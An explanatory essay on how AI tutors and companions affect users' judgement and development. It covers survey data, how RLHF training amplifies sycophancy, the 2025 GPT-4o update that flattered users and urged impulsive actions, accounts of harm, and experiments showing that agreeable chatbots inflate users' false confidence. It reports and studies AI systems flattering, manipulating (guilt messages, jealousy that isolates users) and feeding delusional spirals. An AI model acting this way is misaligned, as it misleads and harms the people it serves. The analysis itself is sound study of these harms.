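# Epistemic and developmental harm from AI tutors and companions

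## How do AI tutors and companions come to influence what users believe and do?

Conversational AI systems answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Nearly all of them run on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. People have used them to study, write and look things up since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and many now also talk to them about their own lives.

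An *AI tutor* is any AI system that someone uses to learn something, whether a company built it for teaching or it is a general chatbot that a pupil uses for homework. An *AI companion* is one that someone uses for company, emotional support or personal advice, whatever the seller intended. A person can use the same program as both.

AI tutors and companions both have some influence over what people believe, how they work and how they deal with others. Much of that influence is welcome, as when a good explanation changes someone's beliefs. People disagree about whether it can also harm a person's judgement (an epistemic harm) or how they develop abilities, habits and character (a developmental harm).

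### The systems in use

Some companies and charities build AI tutors specifically for teaching, such as Khanmigo, from the American non-profit Khan Academy. If a pupil is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, a tutor of this kind would ask what she could do to both sides to get rid of the 5, then wait for her to try. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini will usually write out the subtraction and the division and give the answer, x = 5, unless she asks for hints.

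NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who gets sample test questions from chatbots and answers them himself. But when he was scared of failing a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He was then using the homework helper as a companion. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) looks at how systems behave instead of sorting them by product type because a general chatbot "can become a companion in private".

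Companion apps such as Character.ai and Replika offer the user a character with a name and a personality. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend might tell the character about it at midnight. The character might answer that this sounds painful, ask what the friend said, and perhaps mention the friend by name the next day. AI toys put a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection inside a stuffed animal or a small robot. If a five-year-old tells a toy bear she is afraid of the dark, the toy sends her words to a language model and might reply with a story about a brave cub.

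### Who uses them

Most American teenagers have tried AI, as have many younger children. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Of the teens, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used it too, although the most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. Only 11% of teen users said they enjoy it "a lot".

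Schoolwork is one of the main uses. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork, including 10% who used them for all or most of it. In Britain, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates and found that 94% had used AI to help with assessed work. The most common such use was to have a concept explained (61%), and 12% had put AI-written text directly into work they handed in.

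Chatbot use is lower among adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found a higher figure in May, with 65% saying they had used a large language model in the past week. Differences in wording and sampling may explain much of the gap.

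Estimates of how many people use AI for company depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) counts 27% of adult internet users as having significant social or emotional interactions with general chatbots, and a third of those users consider the bot a friend. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) covers dedicated apps and reports that 35% of US adults have tried one but only 8% use one frequently.

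The figures for young people vary just as widely. McClain and colleagues' survey has 12% of US teens getting emotional support or advice from chatbots. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. NPR describes a survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. JED's definition is very broad. It would include Sharda's question about his chemistry test, which might well not count under Gallup's. The pupils also came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, so they are not a random sample, as *JED releases preliminary research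 on how teens are using artificial intelligence* (The Jed Foundation, 2026) explains.

### Why training rewards agreement

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which gives it grammar and many facts but no particular tendency to be helpful. Next, they fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT, the model writes answers to prompts, and the developers score those answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

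For a maths problem, a program can score an answer by checking the result. For most conversation, developers ask people to compare two answers and pick the better one, then train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers by predicting those choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A company can also add ratings from its own users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

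*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or fair judgement warrant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight lean in people's ratings can become a strong lean in a model's behaviour. In simplified form:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × gap)

The gap is how much higher the reward model scores an agreeing answer than a correcting one, and β is how hard the developers push towards high scores. In an invented example, a user states something false, and before this stage the model agrees 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 60 cases out of 100, which in the usual type of reward model makes e^gap equal to 60/40, or 1.5. With β at 1, agreement rises from 30% to 39%. With β at 5, it rises to 76%, even though the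 raters' preference is still only 60 to 40. If they had preferred correction by 60 to 40, a β of 5 would have cut agreement to 5%.

A lot depends on whether raters favour agreement, and they do not always do so. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model draft several replies to each question and kept the top-scoring one. As the number of drafts increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Companies mostly keep their own reward models private, so the share of questions that favour agreement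 could be higher or lower for any given product.

Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may find such replies more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception and mark a correction down as a mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, as users do when they click a thumbs-up button.

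In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, adding a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks alongside changes to memory and other things. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial had liked it, and OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update.

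A similar argument applies to complete answers, though this is an inference from how ratings work, which Shapira and colleagues did not test. Someone who compares a finished essay with three good questions about the essay will often judge the finished essay more helpful, and for many purposes they will be right. But the rating comes minutes after the request, so neither it nor the reward model trained on it reflects whether the user can write the next essay alone. A developer who wants a patient tutor has to reward patience deliberately, for example by asking teachers to do the rating.

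### Memory, personalisation and engagement

A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so many products store notes about the user and add them to the text the model processes before it answers. These notes make advice more relevant, but they also give the model more of the user's opinions to agree with. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. Memory can also raise trust. One respondent in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) trusted AI because "he's completely aware of who I am".

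Personalisation lets users adjust a chatbot's tone and character. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised more personalisation, and more weight on long-term satisfaction, as part of its remedy for the model's flattery. These controls would help users who are tired of flattery, but users who enjoy it could presumably use them to get more.

Social media firms have long treated likes, shares and watch time as signs of value and tuned their feeds to raise them. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that if chatbot makers apply the same logic, they have an incentive to make their products warm and agreeable, because those traits keep people coming back. This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't establish what any particular company optimises for or intends. A firm that charges a flat monthly fee also pays for every extra message, which gives it a reason to limit use, although it still wants the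 customer to renew. With children, use may reinforce itself, since Children and Screens' *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth* reports that their trust in conversational AI grows with use and leads to more use.

### Three routes of influence

The most obvious way AI tutors and companions influence users is by agreeing with them. A user brings a half-formed opinion or a grievance, the system confirms it, and the user leaves more certain. People consult AI on matters where this could do harm. According to Elon University, 67% of AI companion users had sought health and lifestyle advice, 41% had asked about finances, and 11% had used the bot to explore how to vote. Experiments can test whether agreement distorts users' judgement.

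AI tutors and companions also influence users by doing work for them. Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for handing a mental task to a tool. It is often harmless, as with a shopping list, but it becomes *over-reliance* when the person ends up worse at the task, or less willing to try it, once the help is gone. Researchers test for this in learning trials by taking the help away.

The remaining route affects groups of users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, so a few models now answer a very large number of people. If those people get similar replies when they ask for essay ideas or a view on the news, this may lead to *homogenisation*, a fall in the variety of opinions, ideas or styles across a group. Training may add to it, because optimising a model more strongly for high scores concentrates its output on the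 few answers that score best.

Sycophancy and homogenisation can have opposite effects on users' opinions. A model that tells two political opponents they are each right keeps their views apart, while a model that gives both the same answer brings their views closer together. The outcome probably depends on whether users reveal their opinions before they ask.

### How to read the experiments

Surveys can show how common these uses are, but they are poor at showing effects. In the Gallup survey that Gault describes, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. They may have turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may have caused both. Users' own assessments are not much better evidence, because users can't observe how they would be doing without the chatbot. Rainie and Anderson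 found that 39% of users think they are growing overly dependent on AI for answers. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, three in ten US adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it.

A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives the AI. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 pupils to practise algebra with a chatbot and another 100 to practise with a textbook. A week later, everyone sits the same test without AI, which measures their *unassisted performance*. Because chance has no connection with talent, motivation or family income, the groups should be alike apart from luck. Any difference in scores too large for luck to explain therefore comes from using the chatbot instead of the textbook. A comparison with a human tutor might give a different result.

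Suppose the chatbot group averages 60 points and the textbook group 64. To compare this result with those from other tests, researchers divide the 4-point gap by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the *effect size* is −0.2 standard deviations. An average pupil in the chatbot group would then rank at about the 42nd percentile of the textbook group instead of the 50th.

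With only 100 pupils in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −0.48 to +0.08, which includes zero. With 400 pupils in each group and the same averages, it would run from −0.34 to −0.06. When a small trial shows "no significant effect", it may have been too small to detect one.

In a *preregistered* study, the researchers file a public plan for what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see the data. This guards against picking the result afterwards. If a tool has no effect, a team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes still has about a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for significance by luck, and it could then publish only that one. With the plan on file, readers can see that this has happened. Preregistration does not improve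 a badly designed test, or show that results from a week of algebra practice apply to years of schooling.

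## What counts as harm to a person's beliefs or development?

A trial that gives some pupils a chatbot and others a textbook can measure the difference in their scores. To call that difference a harm, someone also has to decide whether the right comparison is a textbook, a good teacher or a better chatbot. Philosophers disagree about which comparison matters, and some think harm does not depend on a comparison at all.

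### Worse off than otherwise

The leading definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*. Hanna (2015) defends a version of it in *Harm*, on which an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for her, on the whole, than they otherwise would have. If flu keeps a girl home from a school trip she would have enjoyed, the flu has harmed her. The *baseline* is what would otherwise have happened.

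*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two baselines, a world without the AI companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A companion harms someone if that person ends up worse off overall than in at least one of these worlds. Suppose a companion acts jealous whenever its user mentions his friends, and he stops seeing them. If a more responsibly designed companion would not have had this effect, the jealous one has harmed him, even if he would have been just as isolated with no companion.

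The same test applies to tutors. Suppose a pupil uses an AI tutor for a year, then sits a maths exam without it and scores 68. With no tutor, she would have scored 65. With a better tutor, which made her try each problem before it helped, she would have scored 75. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, the tutor harmed her because she scored 7 points lower than she would have with the better one, even though she learned more than she would have with no tutor.

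Even the 65 depends on the assumption that she would otherwise have worked alone from a textbook. If the school bought the tutor to replace a teacher who would have got her to 72, the tutor left her 4 points worse off.

The "more responsibly designed" baseline also needs a limit, because one can always imagine a better tutor. If every conceivable improvement counted, every tutor would harm every pupil. Knox and colleagues compare with realistic alternatives, which suggests a tutor that a careful developer could have built at the time. They also do not count a failure to benefit someone as a harm. This fits poorly with the pupil's case, since her 7 missing points look a lot like a benefit she failed to get.

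The philosopher Alastair Norcross concludes that no act simply harms anyone, because an act is only better or worse for a person than a particular alternative. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the ordinary view that some acts do simply harm people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the word "harm" but think that "was this harmful?" is incomplete without a baseline, just as "was this treatment effective?" is incomplete until someone specifies whether the comparison is with no treatment or another drug. This seems right for AI tutors. Two people can agree that the pupil scored 7 points less than she would have with a better-designed tutor, and still disagree about whether anyone owed her that design.

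### What an average can hide

Richens and colleagues also turn the definition into a formula, which in simplified form is:

harm = baseline well-being − actual well-being, or zero if the person is no worse off

Benefit is calculated in the same way as harm, but with the comparison reversed. Across a group, the average benefit minus the average harm equals the average effect, which is what researchers usually report from a trial.

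Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But the second treatment harms people who would have lived without it, about 10% of all patients, while the first harms nobody.

Suppose one AI tutor raises every pupil's score by 3 points, while another raises half the pupils' scores by 13 and lowers the other half's by 7. Both produce an average gain of 3 points, but across all pupils the uneven tutor produces an average benefit of 6.5 and an average harm of 3.5. A school that gave harm twice the weight of benefit would score the uneven tutor at 6.5 − 7, or −0.5, and would prefer no tutor.

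An average effect of zero in a trial does not show that the tutor harmed nobody, because it may have helped some pupils and harmed others. Separate results for weaker and stronger pupils would help reveal this, but no trial can observe the same pupil both with and without the tutor over the same period.

### Failing to benefit someone

A well-known difficulty for the counterfactual account is that it seems to treat some failures to benefit as harms. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the decision seems to count as a harm, yet most people would say that Batman merely failed to do Robin a favour. The distinction matters because, as Shiffrin (2012) emphasises in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, people generally think there is more reason to avoid harming than to provide benefits of a similar size. It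 also affects who can ask for compensation.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with this by adding a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves her below the default and another available action would have left her better off. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so he isn't harmed. If he were a professional golfer's caddy who had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and he would be harmed. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects to tip.

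If the default is 65, the pupil's score of 68 involves no harm. If the school had promised her parents the kind of progress that leads to a 75, the same score does involve harm. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for setting the default, and they think it a strength of their account that it shows where people disagree. They describe a patient who dies after an AI system misses a tumour that a human would probably have spotted. The family compares his death with what would probably have happened if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, so the comparison should be with what could have happened under the policy of using it. A school could make the same argument for a tutor that helps most pupils and fails a few.

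Hanna instead accepts that some failures to benefit are harms. Suppose Batman fully intends to hand over the clubs until the Joker talks him out of it. If the Joker harmed Robin, then Batman's change of mind did too, because it had the same effect. But if Batman had only briefly considered the gift, Robin might well have gone without the clubs anyway. By this reasoning, a company that had the 75-point tutor ready and replaced it with a cheaper one just before launch would have harmed the pupil. If nobody had thought of the better design, the company would only have failed to help her more.

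In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) argues that harm depends on where the person ends up. Blocking an improvement harms someone if she is badly off in that respect and stays badly off. Warming Bob's room so that his cold lasts another day harms him, but stopping a pill from turning a healthy Bob into a bodybuilder does not. Similarly, a weak tutor that replaces a better one harms the pupil if 68 is a failing mark, but not if it is a comfortable pass. This view fits the idea that schools owe every child a decent minimum. It also implies that keeping a good pupil from becoming outstanding is never a harm, which is harder to accept.

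### Abilities lost and abilities never acquired

The counterfactual account has two main alternatives. On the *temporal* account, a person suffers a harm when she is worse off than she was before. Zhou (2024) defends a version of this account in *What it means for an event to harm*. On the *non-comparative* account, a person suffers a harm when she is badly off, whatever her past or her alternatives. The table applies the three accounts to some invented cases.

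| Case | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pupil scores 68, up from 50 a year earlier | Harm compared with the better tutor, none compared with no tutor | No harm | Harm only if 68 is a bad level |
| An accountant who relies on AI gets slower at mental arithmetic but stays well above average | Harm, if she would have kept her speed | Harm | No harm |
| A ten-year-old who relies on AI never learns to write a paragraph | Harm, if he would have learned | No harm | Harm |
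| A law student gets better at research and worse at speaking without notes | Harm in speaking, if she would have kept the skill | Harm in speaking | Harm only if she now speaks badly |

The temporal account works well for adults whose skills fade, but badly for children. A child's abilities grow every year almost regardless of what happens, so a child who learns far less than he could have will still be better off than before. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) raises a related problem with a person born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. The non-comparative account handles that case but has trouble with a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points, because she has clearly lost something even though she is still very intelligent.

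Unruh combines the two accounts, so a person suffers a harm if she is badly off or her well-being has fallen. This covers the accountant and the ten-year-old. Unruh does not count missing a benefit as a harm, so the pupil is not harmed unless 68 is a bad score.

Unruh imagines that Dora drinks a potion that will improve her athletic ability, and Eric then gives her a second potion that cancels the first. Whether Dora has lost anything depends on whether a talent for future excellence is already part of her well-being. If it is, a child who could have become a good writer, and no longer can, has suffered a loss even though she never wrote well. It is a separate question which of a child's many potentials deserve protection.

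The law student's case requires a distinction between harm in one respect and harm overall. Rabenberg gives the example of a drug that cures a paralysed left hand but paralyses the right little finger. The patient gains a great deal but also suffers a harm. Knox and colleagues ask whether a person is worse off overall. Test scores alone can't show this, because the student's 12-point gain in research and 8-point loss in speaking don't add up to a 4-point gain. Whether she is worse off depends largely on whether she wants to argue in court, and on whether she will still have the AI when she does.

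Unruh also distinguishes suffering a harm from causing one. A ten-year-old who can't write is badly off whatever the reason. But to blame the AI, someone has to show that it made a difference, which is hard to do without comparing how the child writes now with how they would have written without it. Randomised trials make this same counterfactual comparison.

But comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened can excuse companies too easily. Suppose a pupil has one company's chatbot write her essays, and would otherwise have used a rival's. Neither product leaves her worse off than she would have been. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He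 would have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the pupil did not use the rival chatbot, she would have written her own essays without the one she used. This is a sensible way to decide what a company's product did, but a parent who is thinking of banning one app should still consider that the child might use a rival's instead.

### When the user is happy with the result

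Suppose a lonely man who badly wants friends starts talking to an AI companion. Two years later he finds people tiring, prefers the companion, and sincerely says he is content. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when someone forms it by adjusting to their circumstances, often poor ones. The fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour, has an adaptive preference.

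*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems can reshape people's feelings in a similar way. It counts certain effects on a person's emotional life as harms "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual", because emotions direct attention. If the man no longer misses company, he may also stop noticing chances to meet people, and so never find out what he has given up. The argument is philosophical, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

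None of the accounts of harm can settle this case without a view of what makes a life go well. The man may be doing better than before if well-being means getting what one wants, but he is missing something important if friendship is good for people whether or not they want it. Rabenberg imagines a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence and average desires. She does not mind the change, but it seems clear that the injury harmed her.

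But a brain injury is an easy case, because nobody would choose to acquire preferences that way. Good teachers also change what people want. A girl who hates poetry at 13 may love it at 16, a change that might have appalled her younger self. So the disapproval of the man's earlier self isn't enough to show that he was harmed.

Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving a person's immediate desires and serving his desires about those desires. Someone who gives a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit serves only the immediate desire. If a man with an AI companion no longer wants friends but wishes he did, the companion may be working against his own aims. If he doesn't wish that either, it would help to know whether he would approve of how his preferences changed once he understood it, and whether he has tried human company recently. Researchers could ask him again after a month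 with less of the companion and more time with people. If his answer stayed the same, critics would need a better reason to call him worse off than their own dislike of his choice.

### Kinds of epistemic harm

The simplest epistemic harm is a false belief. A tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit, it wrongly answers yes, and she gives up money she could have recovered. Knox and colleagues list deception as a basic harm but define it as wilful misrepresentation, which would leave out an accidental error even though it costs the tenant the same amount.

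Unwarranted confidence differs from false belief because a person can be too confident in something true. Suppose a woman suspects that a colleague took credit for her work, and the evidence makes this 60% likely. A chatbot agrees with her several times without adding any evidence, and she becomes 95% sure. She is right, but she now judges the evidence worse than before and has less reason to ask for the colleague's side. If she made 20 judgements like this one, she would expect about 1 mistake and make about 8.

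AI can also weaken a person's ability to correct her own mistakes, even if all her current beliefs are true. Someone who gets used to reliable answers from a chatbot may stop checking sources or talking to people who disagree with her. She will then be less likely to notice when the chatbot gets something wrong.

*Epistemic autonomy* is the ability to form, test and revise one's own beliefs for reasons one can assess. A person could lose it even if a very accurate AI promptly corrected all her mistakes. She would believe true things without knowing why they were true, and she couldn't tell if the AI stopped being trustworthy. Relying on others does not by itself have this effect. Few patients can check a diagnosis themselves, but they can ask the doctor for reasons, find out about her record and get a second opinion.

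The choice of baseline matters for beliefs too. If the woman had talked to a loyal friend instead of the chatbot, she might have ended up 90% sure. The chatbot raised her confidence by 5 percentage points compared with the friend, and by 35 compared with an adviser who kept to the evidence. Whether overconfidence is bad in itself is also debatable. Someone who thinks only feelings matter to well-being would count it as a harm only if it led to something unpleasant, such as a needless quarrel.

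### Why development has to be judged over time

Developmental harm affects how a person develops over years, and a single test measures only one point in that time. Suppose one pupil's tutor makes her struggle with each problem, and she scores 60 in October. Her classmate, whose tutor gives him answers straight away, scores 70. By June she has reached 80 and he has reached 72. Someone who saw only the October scores would wrongly conclude that her tutor was the harmful one. A small gap can also widen over time, as when a child who is slightly behind in fractions falls much further behind once algebra depends on them.

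Unruh suggests roughly measuring a loss of well-being by multiplying its size by its length in years. If exam points could stand in for well-being, a 10-point shortfall that a pupil made up in six months would come to 5, while a 4-point shortfall that lasted 20 years would come to 80. Unruh admits that this is too simple, since other things may matter. Still, a trial that ends after one term can miss part of the harm, because it can measure how far pupils have fallen behind but not how long they will stay behind.

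A reversible harm is still a harm. Rabenberg says that someone who breaks a sleeper's arm and then restores it perfectly has harmed her and then benefited her. But reversibility affects how bad the harm is. An adult whose French has lapsed can often get it back with practice. A teenager who never learned to persist with a hard problem has no earlier skill to recover. He has to notice the gap, want to close it, and learn the skill while his classmates move on. Even if he succeeds, catching up takes a summer he could have spent on something else.

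Ifländer and colleagues point out that gradual harms may not involve any single reply that a reviewer could mark as wrong. A tutor that gives away the answer to one homework question has probably done no damage. If it does so every evening for three years, the pupil may never learn to work alone.

### Being harmed and being wronged

A person can be harmed without being wronged. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who has a very rare allergic reaction to a prescribed medicine, far worse than the original illness. The medicine harmed her, but the doctor did nothing wrong if he took proper care in prescribing it. Shiffrin notes that avalanches also harm people, and an avalanche can't wrong anyone.

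Hanna warns that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong or badly motivated. This could distort judgements about AI. Someone who distrusts technology companies might see harm in a companion that leaves its users no worse off, while someone who admires an educational charity might overlook the harm its tutor does.

An action can also wrong a person without harming them. In Rabenberg's bodybuilder example, if the pill belonged to Bob, whoever stopped it from working may have wronged him, although his health is as good as before. Or suppose a companion company promises that conversations are private, then secretly uses them to work out which guilt-inducing messages will stop people from logging off. One user ignores the messages and logs off. A trial would show no effect on his judgement or friendships, but he would have good reason to complain that the company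 broke its promise and tried to manipulate him.

Harm in the legal sense may require both a setback and a violation of someone's rights. Shiffrin explains that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held this view in his work on what the state may treat as a crime. On his view, a prosecutor who proved that a tutor had set a child's education back by a year would still have to show that someone had violated the child's rights.

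## Does an assistant that agrees with its users distort their judgement?

The woman who grew surer about her colleague each time a chatbot agreed with her counted one opinion as several pieces of evidence. A chatbot could lead even a careful person into the same mistake if it tailored the evidence it gave her to what she already believed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this could happen and tested it with a number puzzle.

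### How agreement can pass for evidence

Batista and Griffiths imagine a perfect *Bayesian* user, who changes her mind exactly as much as each new piece of evidence warrants. She has a hunch, tells the chatbot about it and asks for more information. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hunch and take its examples from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot gives her the kind of example she would expect to see if her hunch were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as an ordinary sample of the world.

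Suppose 100 people each think it 70% likely that their boss dislikes them and 30% likely that he is just busy. Of the signs they came across, 80% would point to dislike if he disliked them, and 20% would if he were busy. In the model, people voice each explanation as often as they believe it, so 70 of them tell the chatbot that the boss dislikes them and 30 say that he is busy. The chatbot then gives each person a sign that has an 80% chance of matching the explanation they voiced. On average, 62 people receive a sign of dislike, and their belief that he dislikes them rises to 90%. The other 38 receive a sign that he is busy, and their belief that he dislikes them falls to 37%. The average belief across all 100 people is still 70%.

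This holds for any numbers. Write p(h) for the users' belief in a hypothesis h, p(d|h) for the chance of seeing example d if h is true, and P(d) for the overall chance of seeing d, given everything the users believe. Then:

average new belief in h = sum over all d of [p(d|h) × p(h) ÷ P(d)] × P(d) = p(h)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule, which gives the new belief after example d. The P(d) outside the brackets is how often the chatbot produces that example. A sycophantic chatbot produces each example as often as the users expect from their own beliefs, so the two P(d)s cancel. The probabilities of all the possible examples under h add up to 1, which leaves p(h), the belief the users started with, so as a group they have learned nothing.

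Each of them still feels that they are learning. As the chatbot keeps supplying signs that match what each person already believes, about 70 people end up almost certain that the boss dislikes them, and about 30 almost certain that he is busy. If he is busy, the chatbot has made about 70 people almost certain of something false. An unbiased chatbot would have led nearly all 100 to the truth.

The users in this argument are mistaken only about where the evidence comes from. They are not vain, lazy or looking for reassurance. Real people also tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think, which could distort their judgement further.

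### A test with number sequences

To see whether people behave this way, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 adults for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but a typical guess is "goes up by 2".

In each of three rounds, players saw a sequence, told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then produced the next sequence. If a player guessed "goes up by 2", a confirming chatbot might produce 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the actual rule, while a disconfirming one might produce 2-8-14, which fits only the rule.

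| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm players' guesses, although nobody had told it to agree with them. It did this without lying, because its sequences fitted the real rule. Flattery doesn't seem to have been the problem either, since 11.8% of players found the rule with another version that was told to make them feel clever but given no instructions about sequences.

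The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. Among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. Fewer players found the rule with the confirming chatbot (8.4%) than with the contradicting one (14.1%), but this planned comparison was not statistically significant (p = .143). The discovery rate with the default chatbot was significantly lower than with the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone (p = .043).

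The gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is much too large to be luck (95% confidence interval about 13 to 34 points), although this comparison was exploratory. Uneven dropout complicates it a little. In the random group, 16.1% of players left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, so the players who stayed may have been unusually persistent. But even if a similar share gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the success rate with random sequences would still be about 25%.

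Oddly, random sequences worked better than deliberate contradiction. One possible reason is that a contradicting sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but still fits "goes up in equal steps", whereas a random sequence such as 12-4-30 rules out both.

The game took about five minutes, and nobody was attached to their guess. No group played without a chatbot. Wason's original players mostly tested sequences that fitted their own guesses, so people playing alone might have done as badly as those with the default chatbot. The experiment shows that default GPT-5.1 was a much worse source of evidence than a random list, a demanding baseline for a conversation partner.

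### How a conversation can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, follow a single conversation over many rounds. Suppose a woman is unsure whether a vaccine is safe, and starts at 50%. In fact it is safe. Each round has four steps:

1. She gives an opinion. The more she believes that the vaccine is dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
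2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot mentions one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she just said, and may make it up.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

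She trusts the chatbot to be impartial, so she assumes the chance of a report of danger is 3/5 if the vaccine is dangerous and 2/5 if it is safe. Each report of danger therefore multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. She starts at even odds, so one report of danger takes her to 60%, five take her to 88%, and twelve take her above 99%, or about 130 to 1. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so twenty reports of danger and eight of safety would have the same result as twelve of danger alone.

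At 60%, she is more likely to say "dangerous" again, and a sycophantic chatbot will confirm it again. To test whether this feedback loop matters, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled trusting users less often than the sycophantic chatbot did.

They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half became that sure of the falsehood and the other half became just as sure of the truth, depending on which way they first leaned. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply in ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

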